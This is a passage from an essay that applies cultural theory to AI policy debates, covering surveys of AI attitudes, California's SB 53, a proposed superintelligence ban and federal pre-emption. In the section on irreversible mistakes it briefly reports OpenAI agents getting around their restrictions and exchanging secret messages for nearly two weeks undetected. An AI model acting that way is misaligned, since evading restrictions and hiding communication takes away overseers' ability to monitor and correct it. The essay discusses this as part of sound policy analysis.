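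The disagreement about likelihood is at least partly a question of fact. Häggström reports that in 2021 people still usually estimated that it would take decades before AI could challenge human control, but by 2024 the estimates were often under ten years. He attributes the change to rapid progress in generative AI. Cultural theory would look for the cause in how people organize, but new evidence about AI is a simpler explanation. Douglas's claim that no new facts can resolve such a quarrel therefore looks too strong here as well, at least for the part about what AI can do.

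Attention to AI safety does not necessarily come at the expense of AI ethics, or vice versa. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people became more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems after encountering AI safety concerns. He considers the evidence preliminary.

Bristow and colleagues present an argument, not a survey, and say they know of no comprehensive map of views on AI. They fear that if everyone keeps using the stereotypes, people will sort themselves into them. This matters for anyone who wants a clumsy policy, because a consultation with one seat for each camp could encourage the sorting by rewarding the people who fit the labels best.

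### Surveys of worldviews and AI

Surveys can test the mapping on people who have never joined a camp. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt. In April and May 2021, the researchers surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme, most of whom worked in technology. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with four statements each, and added scales for general risk aversion and scepticism about technology.

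They then built a statistical model of the public's attitudes and compared it with a version in which these four values had no direct effect. The table shows the share of the variation in each attitude that each version explained.

| Attitude to AI | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| It will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| People should use it | 46.1% | 47.0% |
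| It needs careful management | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Government should regulate it | 8.4% | 20.1% |

The values added between 12 and 15 percentage points for every attitude except support for using AI, where beliefs about its benefits were the main predictor. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues urge caution about the figures for use because of a statistical problem with that variable. The gains are substantial, but they come from all four values together, and two of the four are not from cultural theory. The scepticism scale also included the statement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and agreeing with that is close to giving an opinion on AI.

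More individualistic people tended to support the use of AI, as the mapping predicts. More egalitarian people did too, although egalitarianism usually goes with suspicion of new technologies. Among the public, egalitarians were more favourable than others even to AI-controlled weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies.

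Among the technology workers, those who were more egalitarian were less supportive of AI weapons, as one would expect from the mapping. Perhaps egalitarians turn against such uses once they know more about them. The workers were also more egalitarian and less individualistic than the public, yet much keener on using AI, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. This fits the mapping less well, because enthusiasm for AI evidently does not require an individualist worldview.

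There is also some sign that workers are not as fatalistic as supposed. People in manual jobs tended to expect more benefit than others from AI's effect on work and the economy, which resigned workers should not expect. All these answers predate ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a great deal since then. A more basic limitation is that the survey has no separate scale for either hierarchy or fatalism, so it cannot properly test whether the safety camp's views are hierarchical, which is the most doubtful part of the mapping.

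### Four classes of concern

A more recent study seems at first to find the four ways of life in public opinion. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used answers that 5,255 US adults gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024. They applied latent class analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four:

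| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer about AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, with the most trust in AI |

It is a coincidence that the number of classes matches the number of worldviews in cultural theory. Rafe and colleagues did not measure worldviews, and their four classes do not correspond to hierarchy, individualism, egalitarianism and fatalism. The choice of four was also partly a judgement. The main measure of fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried, but the gains became smaller after four, and a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5 per cent of the sample.

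Rafe and colleagues inferred worldviews from a second set of answers. People who were more worried about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems in their communities. The researchers take this as evidence for cultural theory, reasoning that a worldview shapes how people see many different dangers.

I think the result suggests the opposite, if it suggests anything. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* (2012) that the theory links distinct ways of life to distinct sets of perceived risks. It predicts that people will worry selectively, with egalitarians and individualists alarmed by different dangers. A person who worries more about everything could just be anxious, or could tend to choose the strongest answer on a questionnaire. The differences were also modest. On a three-point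 scale for the seriousness of phone use while driving, the most and least worried classes averaged about a quarter of a point apart.

In any case, the survey could not have separated the AI camps, because none of its six questions about specific AI risks asked about losing control of advanced AI. They covered bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate content, weaker human connection and job losses.

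### Choosing among kinds of regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked about policies rather than fears. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked nationally or internationally. Varying the combinations let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

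People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. This was the largest effect, about four times the size of the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but it did not vary with whether they were on the political left or right.

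That last result does not count against cultural theory, whose types cut across left and right. A better test would be whether people who choose government control also tend to choose the other parts of a hierarchical programme, as the theory predicts. Lundgren and Tallberg mainly report the average effect of each feature, which cannot show this. Their proposals also offered control by states or companies but not by affected communities, so egalitarians had no option that really fitted.

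Two of their findings are more encouraging for the theory and its recommendation. People had no clear preference between governments and firms on AI in the workplace, but preferred governments on AI in policing and war. This fits the claim that one person can follow different ways of life in different settings. On average, people also rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests a mixed policy would not meet overwhelming public resistance.

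### Attitudes are not ways of organizing

Researchers disagreed over how to measure worldviews long before the debate about AI. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in the 1990s that cultural theory's scales explained only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risks, often a tenth or less. Another problem was that the early questionnaires scored people separately on each of the four outlooks, and many respondents scored highly on more than one.

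Kahan responded by changing the measurement. His version of the theory, called cultural cognition, places each person on two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. This gives everyone a single position, and supporters say the scales are more reliable and predict risk perceptions better. Kahan also proposed a psychological mechanism in which people process information in ways that protect their standing in the group they identify with.

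This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about weak prediction, but it has drawbacks. Fatalism disappears as a separate outlook, and hierarchy becomes the opposite of egalitarianism. The shorter version of the scales was not reliable in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' pilot surveys either, so they kept only the positively worded statements. They also analysed the two values separately, whereas Kahan's hypothesis concerns the combination, so their results do not fully test his version.

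Even with better scales, surveys would not fully measure what Douglas's theory is about. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) describes the theory as a framework for understanding how groups interpret danger and come to trust or distrust institutions. Questionnaires record the attitudes of individuals, usually without asking how they live or work with others. The theory assumes that these attitudes and social relationships are linked. *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (2016) shows this assumption when it describes such a setting as composed of people "presumably behaving according to the corresponding cultural bias". Studies of the AI camps would need to test whether that is true.

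The mapping changes if the camps are classified by how they are organized instead of by their opinions. DAIR still looks egalitarian, since it says its community collaborators take part in research from the first idea to publication. But parts of the safety camp may look egalitarian too. Bristow and colleagues describe a safety community with its own culture and norms, and report that critics see safety researchers as a cloistered group from a narrow range of elite universities. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and Wildavsky associated warnings of catastrophe with close-knit groups that have few formal ranks. Safety researchers inside large companies or government institutes, however, work under quite different conditions.

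This is an illustration, and it relies partly on the camp's critics, who are not neutral. A proper study would record how people join and leave each organization, who settles disputes and how much rank counts before comparing what members fear. If safety groups turned out to be close-knit and without ranks, the theory would predict that they favour a halt over expert licensing and have trouble keeping dissenters.

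## Proposals and laws that test the model in AI policy

Cultural theorists wrote their advice for policymakers, but they have offered almost none on AI. Verweij, Ney and Thompson do not appear to have published any work applying clumsy solutions to AI. The closest thing to a prescription is in *Risk and Culture*, an unsigned entry on You On AI, the reference site that matched the AI camps to the theory's types. The entry says that only arrangements that include every cultural position get roughly correct results over time, but it names no AI policy that would do so.

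### Proposals to bridge the camps

Others have proposed ways to bridge the camps without using the theory, such as a political coalition between the safety and ethics camps. Its supporters reason that the same few companies decide what to build, and everyone else bears the risk, whether today's AI is a crude imitator of human text or close to superintelligence. They argue that slowing the research, deflating the hype and putting the companies under public scrutiny would be the remedies in either case, so the camps would not have to agree on which harm matters most.

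This coalition could win votes, but it is not a clumsy solution, because it treats accelerationists as opponents to defeat and nobody has to answer their objections. It also asks the safety camp to accept the ethics camp's view of corporate power as the villain. In cultural theory's terms, the coalition only adds supporters to the egalitarian story.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues come closer to cultural theory in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They reject the assumption, which they find in much AI alignment research, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on values. They treat disagreement as permanent and borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a "polychrome quilt", in which courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise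 are the stitches that hold unlike patches together. Their examples of fairness also resemble the theory's: equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort and respect for rank.

The two approaches differ over what makes an arrangement last. A clumsy solution is supposed to last because it answers every outlook. Leibo and colleagues accept that a rule can also last because the state enforces it, because powerful people benefit from it, or out of habit, even while others resent it. I find this more realistic, but it is a problem for cultural theory because if one-sided rules can last, a policy's survival does not show that it included everyone.

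*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that AI developers can collect many people's preferences and still impose one way of describing the world, for example by reducing a community's judgement to a yes-or-no label. The paper recommends that affected communities help define the criteria, that disagreement stay visible and that institutions allow revision. Egalitarians would welcome these recommendations, but they offer a company racing its competitors little reason to adopt them.

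### An illustration: selling a hacking agent

None of these proposals describes what a clumsy AI policy would contain. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to sell an AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws. Security teams could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into other people's.

- For hierarchists, a public agency tests the agent before release and sets a limit on what it may do without supervision.
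- For individualists, the company can sell to vetted customers as soon as the agent passes, then to more of them as its safety record grows. Private testing firms compete to do the later checks.
- For egalitarians, hospitals, volunteer programmers and others who would suffer from an attack get paid seats on a panel that can halt the next stage of the release.
- Fatalists would not attend the panel, so victims of an attack receive compensation from a fund without having to file a claim.

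As at Nocera Inferiore, each party could accept the package for its own reasons. The hard part is setting the agency's limit, because a very low limit amounts to a ban and a very high one lets the company do as it likes. Cultural theory does not help anyone choose the number. Researchers could test the policy by counting break-ins and repaired flaws and comparing the results with those of plain licensing for a similar product.

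### Three American policies

California's SB 53 has some of the same features. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models.

SB 53 followed something like the hierarchical route to clumsiness, in which experts assemble a solution from above. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement that group's recommendations.

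The law also had support from more than one camp. A California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Economic Security campaigns mainly on economic fairness, while Secure AI Project concentrates on severe risks from AI. The two camps can therefore form a coalition, at least for a moderate law.

The second policy is much more drastic. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarize the bill they introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

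Sanders argues for the bill in egalitarian terms. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, he objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But his remedy, a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers, is hierarchical. Cappelletti (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

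The third policy would use federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. The clearest attempt was a clause in the 2025 budget bill. The version that the House of Representatives passed in May would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. President Donald Trump pursued the same aim with an executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied largely on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

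The table illustrates how cultural theory would sort the contents of the three policies. For pre-emption, it uses the House's clause because that clause had a definite text and outcome.

| | SB 53 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ten-year pre-emption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Introduced, not law | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Hierarchy | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office. No licence is needed. | A federal agency reviews advanced systems, advised by experts. | States lose power to regulate, and no federal regulator takes over. |
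| Individualism | Companies keep trade secrets and can release models without approval. Fines go up to $1 million. | Development pauses. Violators face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty". | Companies get ten years free of most state AI rules. |
| Egalitarianism | Whistleblowers get protection, and the state plans a public computing cluster. Local governments lose power to regulate frontier developers. | Strict precaution applies to everyone, but affected communities get no formal role. | States and cities can no longer enforce their own precautions. |

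SB 53 is the only one of the three policies that gives every active way of life something substantial, and the only one that became law. This pattern fits the theory of clumsy solutions, but the table sorts the policies after their fates were known or partly known, which is also the weakness of the theory's older case studies. Ordinary bargaining explains the pattern just as well, because a mild bill draws less opposition than a drastic one, and the Assembly committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

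A table of provisions also cannot show how much each one is worth. Companies benefit immediately from the freedom to release a model without permission. But for CalCompute, the computing cluster, SB 53 only sets up a consortium to design a framework, which is far from giving public researchers computers they can use.

No one can yet judge whether SB 53 will last, because it has been in force for less than a year. Its passage also doesn't show that it will prevent harm. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, wrote that it could become a template for other states if Congress did not override such laws. If Congress did override them, SB 53 might fail for reasons unrelated to how well it balanced outlooks within California.

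### When a mistake cannot be undone

Clumsy solutions leave room for trial and error, the individualist's way of handling risk. In *Clumsy solutions for wicked problems*, Grint advises leaders in public services to support experiments and accept errors. This makes sense when a hospital changes how it books appointments, but much less for an AI that might permanently escape human control, because nobody could then apply the lesson.

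People can learn from an error, even a recoverable one, only after someone notices it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

Cultural theorists recommend clumsy solutions for wicked problems in particular. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists the features that Rittel and Webber gave such problems, and one is that they leave no opportunity to learn by trial and error. Trial and error is one of the main ingredients of a clumsy solution, so part of what the theorists recommend may not work on the problems they recommend it for.

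In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that society has only one chance to regulate AI, because legislators can change a rule once they know more. They recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. In the blog post *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the engineer prof serious (2026) adds that rules against speculative harms can obstruct the experiments needed to understand a risk.

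These are good reasons to keep rules easy to revise, but revising a rule does not necessarily undo harm already done. Engineers could examine a burst boiler and build a safer one. The engineer's alternative, to watch closely and intervene quickly, also depends on having time to intervene.

Defenders of clumsiness can better reply that clumsy solutions also include precaution. A government could allow experiments only where people could repair the damage. I think this is right, but it is a partial concession. Individualists and egalitarians disagree about how fragile the world is, so they will also disagree about which damage is repairable. Someone has to decide, and where they judge the damage irreparable, the policy follows precaution alone.

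### Choices that do not divide

A company can't split the decision to train a particular AI system the way a town can split landslide protection, by building part of a barrier and planting trees on the rest of the slope. If one camp thinks the system could kill everyone and another thinks it could cure most diseases, partly training it would satisfy neither camp.

When negotiators cannot compromise on whether to allow training, they can often still bargain over the conditions, such as when it may start, who inspects it, how much computing power it may use and what would oblige the company to stop. The superintelligence bill already varies the conditions a little by banning one class of system permanently and pausing the rest only until rules exist. A government can also compensate the losing side elsewhere, for instance by paying for medical research that uses narrower AI.

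One thing open to bargaining is the bill's definition, which covers systems that already have human-level abilities and those that people could "easily" modify to reach them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban. A narrower definition would partly meet that objection and still forbid the systems that the safety camp fears most.

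But conditions do not help someone who thinks any version of the system would be too dangerous. The government then has to choose, and only the modest form of clumsiness remains, in which officials hear the losing side and explain why they decided against it. This may still be worthwhile because people sometimes accept a defeat they consider fair. However, it does not combine the outlooks. Every possible decision would exclude one of them, so the claim that exclusion leads to failure would apply to every decision.

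### Disputes about facts

Compromise is a bad way to settle a question of fact. If one group says that a monitoring tool catches 90 per cent of an AI's attempts to deceive its users and another says 10 per cent, they should test the tool rather than agree on 50 per cent, which is probably wrong.

Leech and colleagues argue that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of ten major AI problems are not wicked. Garfinkel, who wrote that part of the paper, separates facts from values. City plumbing is not a wicked problem because engineers know how to design it well and can tell whether it works. A mass-transit system is closer to one because each option has many good and bad consequences to weigh. He considers the scientific limits of current AI more like plumbing, since researchers can test whether they have overcome them.

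This is a weaker objection to clumsy AI policy than it first appears, because the same passage calls the problems that directly involve human values, including alignment and governance, "better candidates" for wickedness. People who want democracy and people who want to protect a ruling elite would disagree about what counts as a solution to AI governance. Doker (2025), in *The wicked nature of AGI*, applies Rittel and Webber's theory directly to governing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or surpass people across many fields.

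Governments must also often decide before they have all the facts. The choice between allowing a system until someone proves it dangerous and forbidding it until someone proves it safe depends on what a society values, even if both proofs would be purely technical. Researchers should test whatever they can under rules that all camps accept beforehand, and clumsy solutions should be used to decide what to do while the answer is uncertain.

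That division requires people to accept the results. Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate facts from values cleanly, because each culture has its own standards of evidence. But they also distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Better information might resolve at least some of the disagreement about when AI could challenge human control.

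### Unequal money and access

Requiring officials to respond to every group does not give the groups equal power. AI companies can pay lobbyists, threaten to move and offer expertise that governments lack. If a policy needs their agreement, they can keep refusing until little of the policy is left.

Such pressure can continue after a law has passed, as it did with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission announced it would revise the act before it was fully in force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that the Trump administration had apparently pressed for looser rules, especially for very large American companies. Civil society groups that had worked hard for the act feared losing what they had won. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* calls the act a case study in how accelerationist pressure can undermine governance.

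SB 53 is open to the same suspicion. Its path from a vetoed bill to a much narrower law could reflect officials learning from experts or companies getting most of what they wanted. The law's text fits both explanations, so a researcher trying to tell them apart would need to know who met the governor's staff, what they asked for and which requests succeeded.

The best reply is that groups can be heard without being given a veto. Officials can pay poorer groups to take part, publish their own contacts with lobbyists, and decide by majority after answering everyone. Supporters of clumsiness could add that choosing one outlook is no protection either, because the richest party is well placed to get its own outlook chosen. I find this persuasive, but it means that a clumsy policy needs rules about money and access to be in place first, and the companies would have good reason to fight those rules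 too.

The imbalance does not always favour accelerationists. Cappelletti reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI disagreed with Trump, who had resisted their calls for more government oversight. Regulation written with their help could still suit large companies better than small ones.

### Rival states

In a democracy, courts, legislatures and elections at least sometimes force opponents to answer one another. No comparable body can make the United States and China answer each other over AI. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that international AI governance has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority or hierarchical coordination. States can therefore attend every meeting and ignore what the others say.

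Cultural theorists could point to their climate forecasts, which favoured domestic action and a nonbinding treaty. Rival states can also cooperate without shared values. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to limit nuclear weapons when each could check what the other had done.

A country that cuts its carbon emissions reduces warming a little whatever its rivals do, but refusing to build a dangerous AI may only gain time if a rival builds one. Software is also harder for outsiders to inspect than missile silos are to count. The superintelligence bill would have the United States seek international agreements but also use export controls. Those controls could slow a rival down, but they would not address its reasons for wanting the technology.
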